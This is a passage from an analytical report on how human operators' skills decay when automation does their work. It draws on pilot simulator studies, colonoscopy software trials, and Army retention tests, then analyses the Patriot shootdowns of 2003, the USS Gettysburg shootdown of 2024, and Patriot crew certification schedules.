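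The navigation test measured something close to lasting skill, because the pilots knew that the computer was off. The fault test measured several things at once, including misplaced trust. A pilot who has always had a warning when an instrument fails may assume that no warning means no fault, and he might stop assuming it as soon as someone points out the mistake.

In both tests, Casner and colleagues compared the pilots with a standard, but nobody had tested the same people before their years with the computer. Navigating by beacon may therefore always have produced more errors than holding a speed. The volunteers were probably more confident than the average pilot, in which case the average pilot would do worse than these results suggest. Even so, the results fit the older experiments on pilots who stopped flying, in which procedural skills faded and control skills lasted. Finding the same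 pattern after two quite different kinds of disuse makes it more believable than results from 16 pilots alone would.

### Does automation free time to keep the skill?

There is a reasonable case that automation should help maintain skills. It is supposed to give pilots more time to follow the flight, and someone who follows closely practises the thinking even though the computer does the work. To check this, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about.

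Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer running and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Mind-wandering was associated with about 30% of the variation in those errors. These pilots also set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (a correlation of 0.76).

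Casner and colleagues took this to mean that pilots who use the freed time to follow the flight keep their skills, while those who set the computer and forget about it lose them. That may be right, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. They recorded what pilots thought about on the day of the test, so the pilots' habits over the previous ten years are a guess. A tired or bored pilot would both daydream and make mistakes, even with no loss of skill. It is also doubtful that telling people to pay attention to a system that seldom fails would work, as Casner and colleagues acknowledged.

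For hand control the freed time apparently doesn't matter much. Drifting thoughts had no significant relation to errors in course, altitude or speed.

### Colonoscopists who kept practising

A study of Polish doctors comes closer to separating the effect of automation from the effect of lack of practice. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

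Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

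Lack of practice can't explain much of this fall. The doctors carried out 648 unaided examinations in the second period against 795 in the first, a drop of less than a fifth, and the second count leaves out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the software came in. Doctors who look for adenomas every week are unlikely to forget how to see them in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If that is correct, the fall reflects a bad habit of attention and effort, and the skill might come back soon after the software was removed for good.

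Two smaller experiments that they cite fit this explanation. In one, doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. In the other, doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected computer support. Neither effect required any skill to fade, because the first was a change in behaviour while the machine was helping and the second came from expecting help.

The fall may also have nothing to do with the software. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. With so many more patients, doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study lacks the figure that would settle this, the time each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors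 do much of the looking. She also thought the two groups of patients probably still differed after the statistical adjustment. Patients in the second period were younger, and younger patients have fewer adenomas, but the fall persisted when the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The examinations done with the software raise a further doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, slightly below the 28.4% they had found without it beforehand, although the difference was not statistically significant. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. So either the doctors' own ability to spot adenomas had declined too much for the software to make up for it, or something about those three months lowered detection for everyone. Budzyń and colleagues preferred the first explanation and suggested that earlier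 trials had exaggerated the software's benefit because doctors in the unaided groups had already worked with it. Zhou replied that nobody could support that claim without examining the design of each trial.

Two more results count against a simple decline in skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063), though these are so rare that a modest change would be hard to detect. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start, as you would expect if those early rates were partly luck.

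*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found no decline in doctors' detection when they worked without the software. The study followed one Japanese centre for three years, with the software installed in half of the examination rooms, and compared 4,712 patients, matched so that the two groups resembled each other. In the rooms without the software, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept improving, and weaker ones showed no significant change. The centre did not randomise its patients, and doctors may look harder when they know someone is counting their finds, so the study doesn't prove that the software improved their skills.

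Early in 2026 the journal *Endoscopy* published letters discussing the two findings. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the Japanese doctors had found more invasive cancers in the rooms without the software, and suggested that the software distracts doctors by drawing their eyes to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese group answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that the tumours, which averaged about two centimetres, were large enough to see without software. They also conceded that the studies of deskilling differ too much in length, patients and method for firm conclusions. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

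In both studies the doctors alternated between aided and unaided work, like a battery that switches between semi-automatic and automatic mode or a crew that drills by hand on some days. The studies provide little evidence about supervisors who hardly ever identify a target themselves, and the pilots' results are a better comparison for them.

### Willingness to work without the machine

The simulator tests couldn't measure pilots' willingness to fly by hand, because the researchers had taken the automation away and the pilots had no choice. The evidence on willingness is thinner. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press article, reported that pilots avoid flying by hand on ordinary flights because they don't want to trigger alerts in the systems airlines use to monitor flight data. These pilots may have the skill to fly by hand, but if they avoid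 it for years they get little practice and can lose that skill.

Airlines have reasons to be cautious about letting crews practise manual flying. Ebbatson began his thesis with an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport by hand in good weather. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director never prompted them to descend, and they were slightly too high. They turned it off and continued on raw instrument data, but the pilot couldn't hold the aircraft steady. It lost too much speed, landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. The investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's manual flying as a significant contributory factor. Practice at flying by hand would have prevented the accident, but the accident happened during such practice.

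Operators don't always become reluctant to take manual control. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought skill mattered to operators partly because it let them know they could take over if they had to. But such confidence can be misplaced. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots whom Gillen tested rated their own flying higher than they then performed in the simulator.

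## How well do identification, abort and degraded-mode skills last?

Evidence from pilots and doctors applies only partly to weapon crews. In the 1970s and 1980s, the US Army retested some of its soldiers weeks or months after training, and the results are fairly direct evidence of how long identification skills last. The evidence on abort and degraded-mode skills comes from related jobs, such as flying a simulated spacecraft or directing artillery fire.

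### Recognising a shape

Air-defence gunners once identified aircraft mainly by eye. According to Army Study Guide's *Visually Identify Threat Aircraft*, an unofficial training page, the standard is to name a threat aircraft and report it to the commander within 15 seconds of detecting it. According to the page, the Army cared less about this skill after the Second World War because guided missiles replaced large anti-aircraft guns, planners assumed that American forces would keep control of the air, and crews came to rely on electronic identification. The Army still defends the skill. The Federation of American Scientists (2017), a research group that publishes government documents, quoted the updated Army recognition manual: "Soldiers cannot blindly depend on automation to do their jobs for them."

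*Target Acquisition and Analysis Training System (TAATS)* (Heuckeroth, Smith and Shope, 1988) tested how long soldiers could remember how to identify tanks and other armoured vehicles. Learning to tell vehicles apart from pictures is much like learning to identify aircraft. Soldiers at Fort Hood in Texas studied 30 vehicles for about four hours over three days, using slides and spoken descriptions. The test had 60 slides, with two views of each vehicle. For each slide, the soldier had to say whether the vehicle was friendly or a threat and then try to name it.

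The day after training, 48 soldiers correctly judged friend or threat on an average of 40 of the 60 slides, and correctly named what was shown on fewer than ten. About three weeks later, the averages were 36 and just over five. At six weeks they were 38 and seven, and the 14 soldiers who came back at nine weeks showed no further loss. Nearly all the forgetting happened in the first three weeks.

Part of the small recovery at six weeks came from seeing real vehicles. The Texas National Guard usually came to Fort Hood in July to train with several of the types on the slides, and scores on those types rose. When Heuckeroth and colleagues excluded from the analysis the vehicles that soldiers could have seen around the base, the improvement in naming was no longer significant.

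These soldiers never became good at the task. Someone guessing "friend" or "threat" on every slide would get about 30 right, and three weeks after the course the group did only about six slides better than that. Even the day after training, soldiers correctly classified the American M60 tank, a type present at their own base, as a friend on only about half of its slides. The long list of vehicles may have been part of the problem. In another Army experiment, observers who had only five vehicles to learn identified them almost perfectly after brief training.

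A refresher course worked well at first. Nineteen soldiers took the course twice, three or six weeks apart. The number of slides they named correctly rose from one to seven after the first course, fell to five before the second, and then rose to twelve. Lessons took about half an hour in the second course, down from 40 minutes in the first. Between the courses, the soldiers lost about a third of their gain in naming but only about a tenth of their gain in telling friend from threat.

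But the refresher didn't slow the forgetting. Among 13 soldiers tested after their second course, the number of names they got right fell from 15 to 10 in three weeks and then held steady. The drop followed much the same pattern as after the first course, but their scores levelled off higher. Soldiers with higher aptitude scores learned more names but forgot them at about the same rate as everyone else.

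Heuckeroth and colleagues estimated that soldiers would need eight or nine rounds of training to name 80% of the slides, but they extrapolated this from two rounds. They also advised that units need not retrain before the ninth week if the three-week level was acceptable, though a score of five names out of 60 hardly seems acceptable. The samples were small because many of the 180 soldiers who started dropped out or missed sessions, and taking the same test repeatedly may have given the rest some practice.

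### Recognising an aircraft and deciding what to do

Gunners of the Redeye, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, had to identify an aircraft and decide whether to shoot, which is closer to an air-defence supervisor's job. In 1977 and 1978, Army evaluators tested them on two skills.

In one test, the gunner tracked a moving target in a simulator and was scored on the probability of a hit. The other was a paper test with 18 drawings. For each drawing, he had to identify the aircraft, judge how much of the sight's range ring it filled, and choose the right action from a table he had memorised. He scored only if he got all three right.

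Tracking skill also declined after training school. Three groups of gunners left school with a hit probability of about 0.78, which fell to between 0.58 and 0.68 within three to six months. By then, fewer than half of the gunners in the first evaluation had received any Redeye training in their units. After ten months of unit training, one group of 13 was back at 0.80.

On the decision test, two groups scored 0.33 and 0.32 at the end of school, and 0.32 and 0.29 later in their units. These stable scores don't show that the skill lasted, because the gunners had never learned it. Even units that practised for about five hours a month reached only 0.4. Aptitude also mattered much more than in tracking. Gunners in the second-highest aptitude category scored 0.54 on the decision test and those in the lowest category scored 0.04, compared with 0.81 and 0.66 in tracking.

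This supports the suspicion that some supervisors who fail to step in never had the skill. Retest scores that don't fall are not reassuring if they were low to begin with.

### Identifying a track on a console

A Patriot operator sees a symbol that the system has usually labelled already, rather than an aircraft's silhouette. To identify the aircraft, he can check its response to the radio challenge, its movement, and whether it is flying in an air corridor, which is a route and height that commanders have assigned to friendly aircraft.

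Some of this knowledge doesn't need to last, because corridors and codes change and crews have to learn the current ones anyway. Silhouettes stay the same from one test to the next. Operators do have to remember how different aircraft and missiles behave, and which piece of information to believe when two disagree.

Patriot soldiers interviewed by Drzymala and colleagues rated the potential harm of identification with conflicting information at an average of 3.8 out of 8, and their concern seemed to shrink with experience. They worried more about remembering things. Of their 31 answers to the question of which one skill would most improve supervisory control, eight concerned knowledge of the system, seven critical or adaptive thinking, and six the ability to absorb and retain information, which operators need because they have so much to read to keep up with the system.

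The vehicle experiment gives some reason for optimism, since soldiers remembered whether a vehicle was friend or threat better than they remembered its name, and an operator mostly needs the category. But the soldiers looked at clean, unlabeled pictures and never had to contradict a computer, which is why a supervisor is there. A reasonable guess is that console identification skills decline noticeably within weeks or a few months, but this is inferred from tests with pictures of tanks and drawings of aircraft.

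### Stopping an engagement

Aborting is probably the most fragile of the three skills. Crews get even less practice at it in routine work than they do at firing, and they have very little time to do it. An abort also reverses something the crew has just agreed to do. Whoever calls for one is telling people who are busy with the shot that the label, the officer's decision or his own earlier judgement was wrong.

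An abort may also require several people to act. The assistant might see that the track is turning away, the officer has to listen and decide, and someone has to operate the control. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet, almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order.

Small losses in individual skill can produce a large loss in crew performance. Suppose that for an abort to succeed, someone must notice the problem, speak up and get a decision, and the operator must then carry it out. If each of these four steps works nine times in ten, and the steps are independent, the crew succeeds about 66% of the time. If the success rate of each step falls to eight in ten, the crew succeeds about 41% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the steps in a real crew aren't independent, but testing each person separately could easily miss how much the crew has lost.

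The closest measured task to an abort is an emergency procedure, which people also perform rarely, in a fixed order and on a sudden cue. *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Sitterley and Berge, 1972) reports a spacecraft experiment that included emergency procedures, with gaps of up to six months, in which people lost much of their procedural skill after one month. An abort at a console probably takes fewer steps than a spacecraft emergency, so an operator may well take longer than a month to forget which switches to press.

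The decision to abort is harder to compare with civil flying, where the closest equivalent is abandoning a landing. The exercise that Casner and colleagues set called for a missed approach, so their pilots only had to work out where to stop. A weapon supervisor has to decide whether to stop at all, when the machine he would be overruling is usually right.

An operator also has to let correct engagements proceed. Practising only aborts could teach a crew to abort too readily, and in a missile attack that may lead to more deaths than the mistake it prevents.

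None of this gives a rate of decline for an actual engagement abort.

### Working with part of the system gone

Degraded-mode work that consists of following written steps seems to last quite well. In *Chaparral Skill Retention*, Shields, Joyce and VanWert tested 79 gunners for Chaparral, a short-range, vehicle-mounted air-defence missile system. The gunners trained on six tasks until they made no mistakes. When they reached their units in Europe, an average of 50 days later, their scores had not fallen significantly.

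Their squad leaders then retrained them to the same standard, and their performance slipped only slightly over the next four months. An extra round of training didn't significantly slow the loss on five of the six tasks.

The gunners had the technical manual with them throughout, and the researchers made sure they used it. Shields and colleagues concluded that the manual helps soldiers retain skills and reduces the need for refresher training, though strictly speaking it reduces how much they have to remember. This helps with tasks such as clearing a known fault or reloading a launcher, if the crew has time to look up the steps. It doesn't help much when a radar picture goes wrong in the middle of an attack, or when the fault isn't in the manual.

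Other degraded-mode work requires crews to work out what is going on without their usual equipment. If a battery loses its data link, for example, the crew has to piece together aircraft positions from voice reports. Artillery forward observers, who locate the enemy and report the position to the guns, use a similar kind of judgement. In 1977 the Army's field artillery school compared its students with 45 lieutenants who had graduated and joined field units. Six months after graduating, the lieutenants misjudged the target's position by an average of 612 metres. Students on their first exercise had misjudged it by 382 metres, and the Army's standard was 250.

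Forgetting may not explain all of that gap, because the lieutenants were not necessarily comparable with the students and may have been working on less familiar ground. Still, it is hard to dismiss the finding that officers who had finished the course did worse than beginners.

Airline pilots who had to navigate without the flight computer are the best comparison for an operator who loses a display after years of relying on it. They could still work the equipment but fell behind in planning what came next. An air-defence crew might similarly manage the switch to backup communications but then lose track of the battle.

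### Doing someone else's job

When a system degrades, one person often has to take on another's work. In 1978 Eaton and Neff tested what happens to tank crews when people change places. The crews came from a battalion that had just finished its annual gunnery qualification, and they repeated one of the qualification tests in one of four arrangements:

- Intact crews stayed together.
- Scrambled crews worked with strangers, but everyone kept their usual position.
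- In some crews the commander left, the gunner took his place, and the loader became the gunner.
- Some commanders and drivers kept working together but got new gunners and loaders from outside the armoured force, such as cooks and clerks, who had three days of intensive training.

Only the crews whose members had moved up a position did significantly worse. Crews of strangers working in their usual jobs did about as well as intact crews, and so did the crews with cooks and clerks. Losing an experienced commander may explain the result as much as changing roles does. Still, it suggests that sitting beside someone for months doesn't prepare a person well to do that job, and that a few days of direct practice can help a lot.

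The Patriot soldiers were not very worried about double-hatting, which they ranked last among the eight problems, at an average of 2.8. Evidence from the tank crews and from the student teams studied by Arthur and colleagues gives some reason to think that the soldiers underrated it. The student teams recovered much better when each member had first relearned every role alone.

### The evidence by skill

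The confidence column shows how far each result supports a claim about people who supervise automated weapons.

| Skill | Evidence | Longest interval | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a shape | Heuckeroth and colleagues, armoured vehicles | About 9 weeks | Correct names fell by a third to almost a half in three weeks, then held steady | Moderate |
| Identifying an aircraft and choosing an action | Army tests of Redeye gunners | About 6 months | Scores stayed near 0.3 because gunners had never learned the task well | Moderate on poor learning, low on decay |
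| Identifying a track on a console | Inferred from the two rows above | – | Probably some loss within weeks or months | Low |
| Aborting an engagement | Inferred from emergency procedures tested by Sitterley and Berge | 6 months | Procedures worsened badly after one month | Low |
| Degraded mode, following a manual | Shields and colleagues, Chaparral gunners | About 4 months | Small losses | Moderate |
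| Degraded mode, rebuilding the picture | Casner and colleagues, airline pilots | Years without practice | 15 of 16 made at least one navigation error | Low to moderate |

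## Did lost skill cause the friendly-fire shootdowns?

There is no measured rate of decline for the skill of aborting an engagement, so the closest substitute is the record of crews who needed to abort a real one and failed. Lost skill is one possible reason a crew fails to stop a supervised weapon from destroying a friendly aircraft. The crew may also never have had the skill, may have trusted the machine too much, or may have had too little time or information.

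As a rough test, skill decay wasn't the cause of a shootdown if a crew straight out of training would have made the same mistake. The most detailed public findings cover the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq in 2003 and the cruiser USS Gettysburg's shootdown of an American jet in 2024.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

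The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, though crews could also defend themselves against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's signal. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. The two mistaken shots amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of the American engagements. When real targets are that rare, a large share of a system's shots can be mistaken even if it seldom mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

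The Board thought Patriot's operating methods were a poor fit for these conditions. Operators had learned to trust the software and let it run largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

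The crew sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

The RAF board named eight contributory factors.

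| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Patriot's computer used very broad criteria, drawn from anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq |
| Rules of engagement | The rules did not stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had mislabelled |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |
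| Battery working alone | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used |
| The Tornado's IFF | The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning |
| Routes and airspace control | The planners of the return route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
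| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

Training is the only factor that concerns the crew's abilities, and it is evidence against skill loss. The board described the crew as fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats and covered little about threats specific to Iraq or how to identify false alarms. A crew that had finished the same training the week before would have learned the same habits and would very likely have fired too.

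Better-informed operators might have given less weight to the missing IFF reply. According to the Defense Science Board, the encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. If, to use an invented rate, one friendly flight in a hundred failed to answer, 41,000 sorties would include 410 silent friendly flights, compared with nine ballistic missiles. A missing reply would then be weak evidence that a track was hostile. Operators could reason this way only if someone had taught them how often the system failed.

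Most of the blame for the Tornado shootdown therefore belongs to equipment, rules and organisation. A smaller part belongs to training that never dealt properly with false alarms, and nothing in the board's findings suggests that the crew had forgotten skills they had learned.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, some units kept their launchers on standby, and the second shootdown happened under that arrangement. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

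The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker on the final approach. The seeker detected no ballistic missile, but it detected the F/A-18, which was in the same part of the sky.

An Army board later recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence after the launch to terminate the engagement and had not done so. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias, the tendency to see a mistake as obvious once you know how things turned out. He argued that the crews in both shootdowns had done what they were taught. He never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

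The board and Hawley may both be right, because the board judged what information the director had, while Hawley judged what someone with that training could fairly have done with it. To abort in time, the director had to realise that his order had unintentionally launched a missile. He then had to doubt a track that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and accept that if the track was real, the incoming missile might land on the people he was protecting. The Defense Science Board remarked that investigators of such incidents often have too little data to establish the exact causes. Without a second-by-second record of what the director could see, it's hard to tell how easy the evidence was to notice.

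Skill decay is a somewhat more plausible explanation here than in the Tornado case, because people forget how to do rare tasks like terminating a missile after launch. But decay can't explain the order that set off the launch. Units had adopted the standby arrangement a few weeks earlier at most, so nobody had an old skill in using it to lose.

Hawley thought the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. If he didn't know, the crews had failed to communicate or had never learned the danger. A refresher course in identifying aircraft by hand would not have fixed any of these problems.

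### What "limited standard" meant

The Army's board of inquiry, as Hawley and Mares quote it, concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The RAF board called the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained. Both boards can be right, because crews who had mastered what the Army board called "rote drills" had met every requirement with little practice in judgement.

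The strongest sign that crews had never acquired this judgement, rather than losing it, came after the war. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley and Mares observed a Patriot unit training for a trial of new software, which the Army had developed to correct many of the problems of 2003. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. These soldiers were still being taught the new material, so they had not had long to forget it.

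*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reported that staff at an advanced training facility for Patriot crews frequently remarked that crews needed extensive remedial training before they could use the facility. Hawley blamed inadequate training in the crews' home units, but some crews may have once known the material and forgotten it, so this evidence could support either explanation.

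Much of this testimony comes from Hawley, who had warned in 1992 that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble and so had some reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. But the diagnosis doesn't depend on him alone, because the Army board also criticised the training and the Defense Science Board wanted it improved.

Skill may also have been lost between generations of operators, as Bainbridge feared would happen in automated plants. Hawley wrote that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced both the experience and the training of Patriot crews. The crews of 2003 needed better initial training, and refresher training would have done little for them.

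Much of the Defense Science Board's advice concerned equipment and organisation. It wanted the Pentagon to repair the encrypted IFF, create safe return corridors for aircraft, and share information better between air-defence systems, because a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

It recommended more of a "man-in-the-loop" approach for the crews, in which operators understand and control each engagement. It also recommended training them on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". An unbriefed surprise is a fault or ambiguous target that trainers put into an exercise without warning the crew.

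Hawley and Mares cautioned that replaying the 2003 incidents would not be enough, since some future anomalies would be different. They wanted operators to learn that the system is usually right but sometimes wrong, without coming to distrust it altogether, which is harder to teach and test than a procedure.

Immediately after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get that approval, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

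The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. This prevents the kind of unintended engagement that happened under the tactical director, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because that crew chose to fire.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The Navy released its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little integrated training between the cruiser and the carrier's strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means crew members speaking up firmly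 when they think someone is making a mistake.

Journalists quoted the investigation at greater length, although the Navy had redacted many of its conclusions. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had returned to the Red Sea three or four days before it. Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence, but did not help plan the carrier's air strikes against Houthi forces in Yemen that evening.

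The Houthis hit back sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group, which surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. As aircraft returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed. Two Super Hornets were still in the air, and Gettysburg's displays showed them as "unknown".

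The ship's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile and fired an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile at it. Both of the jet's aviators ejected and survived. About a minute later the crew fired at the second jet, which was coming in to land, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

Several systems that should have exposed the mistake were unreliable. Gettysburg's IFF had failed intermittently and sometimes showed out-of-date information. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

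Several sailors told investigators that IFF problems were frequent, but the sailors on watch during the shootdown did not know that the system wasn't working. An aircraft that doesn't answer looks like an enemy to a sailor who believes that IFF works, and that sailor wouldn't know to fall back on other evidence. A missing reply also misled the Patriot crew in 2003. Practice at identifying aircraft without IFF would have helped Gettysburg's crew only if someone had told them to stop relying on IFF.

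Bad equipment only partly excuses the decision. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that investigators judged the captain's choice to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that people throughout the chain of command had missed warning signs, failed to voice concerns and relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. These findings are evidence that misplaced trust was a cause, along with poor information.

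In both the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, people approved the shot after accepting a wrong identification. Only the F/A-18 in Iraq was shot down by a missile that no one intended to fire. These cases are few, but they suggest that crews should practice questioning an identification at least as much as stopping a launch.

### The five minutes

Gettysburg also shows how slowly a large organisation can react once people suspect a mistake. The strike group's staff got their first sign at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, when their lawyer noticed that a track the displays had identified as a cruise missile now appeared as friendly. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread, but according to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reported that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

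The delay probably mattered less than it sounds, because Gettysburg had launched both missiles by 11:26. An order five minutes later could have protected only aircraft the ship had not yet fired on. An order within seconds of the first launch might have prevented the second jet's near miss, but only a team used to stopping engagements as well as starting them could have given one that quickly.

The strongest case for skill decay as a cause is in the teamwork between the cruiser and the rest of the group. The crews in the drone simulation described earlier lost some of their coordination after gaps of ten weeks or less, and Gettysburg had spent most of the previous six weeks away from the group. A senior Navy officer told reporters that the ship lacked "re-integrated" training opportunities, which implies that some earlier integration had lapsed.

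But the group may not have had much teamwork to lose. A strike group official told investigators that the group's joint exercise should have lasted longer than two days and that "we never really got a chance to learn from the integration." The investigators also criticised the proficiency of watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, on the ship and across the force. That finding covers their proficiency in December 2024 and doesn't show whether they had ever been better.

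Faulty equipment and the organisation's failure to tell watchstanders about the faults seem mostly to blame. Too little joint training comes next, and lapsed practice probably made that worse. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted some of the organisational blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk given the condition of the equipment and the strike group's proficiency.

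The Navy's remedies address both equipment and training. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF fault that turned out to affect more than cruisers, and has begun 15 training initiatives. Navy researchers had already recommended team training after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Later reports attributed the shootdown of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. Early accounts had blamed air defences, which made the incident look like another failure by people supervising automated weapons. Unless a final investigation finds otherwise, it isn't evidence about them. A pilot who picks out and attacks a target himself may misidentify it for many of the same reasons, but he isn't overseeing a machine that has already labelled it and is ready to fire.

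## How often do armed forces refresh and check these skills?

The Patriot crews of 2003 had met the Army's training requirements, which an Army board later judged too low. Under such requirements, a soldier must usually pass a test within a set number of days of joining a unit, and the crew must pass again at set intervals. Pentagon policy requires the services to train people who operate autonomous weapons, but the services choose the intervals and sometimes leave the choice to units.

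In December 2004, US Strategic Command, which coordinates American missile defence across the regional commands, issued a directive that called for initial and periodic certification at every level from the individual to the whole system. It left the details to the services. *Missile Defense Certification* (Biggs, 2008), a thesis by a Navy lieutenant, compares how the Army and the Navy then carried out certification. It covers how often each service evaluated people and reproduces sample score sheets from both, which show what evaluators looked for.

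### The twelve Patriot tables

The Army's 2004 Patriot gunnery manual divides training into twelve *gunnery tables*, a series of increasingly difficult lessons and tests. Tables I to IV teach individual soldiers the basics, Tables V to VIII train them as crews, and Tables IX to XII cover advanced training. Crews certify at Tables VIII and XII.

In Table VIII a battery packs up its equipment, moves, sets up again and fights a simulated air battle in daylight. The battle is one of 17 numbered scenarios. The middle ones last 45 to 60 minutes and include hostile aircraft, ballistic missile raids and equipment breakdowns. Table XII repeats much of this at night, with the hardest scenarios. A Patriot unit must complete Table VIII before it can deploy, according to Lessmeister (2015), in *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification*.

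Under the 2004 manual, as Biggs described it, soldiers had to pass the basic tables within 90 days of reaching their unit. Crews had to pass Table VIII within 180 days of arrival, and again every 180 days until they passed Table XII, which they then took once a year. Read literally, this means the most advanced crews were checked half as often, which makes some sense if overlearning slows forgetting.

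The battery examined its own people on the basic tables. The brigade, two levels up, was responsible for the other tables and usually borrowed evaluators from another of its battalions. A battery lost its certification if one of its crews failed or if it had too few certified crews. It needed at least two for the engagement control station, five for the launchers and two for reloading missiles. Two control station crews can cover a day in 12-hour shifts, with nobody in reserve.

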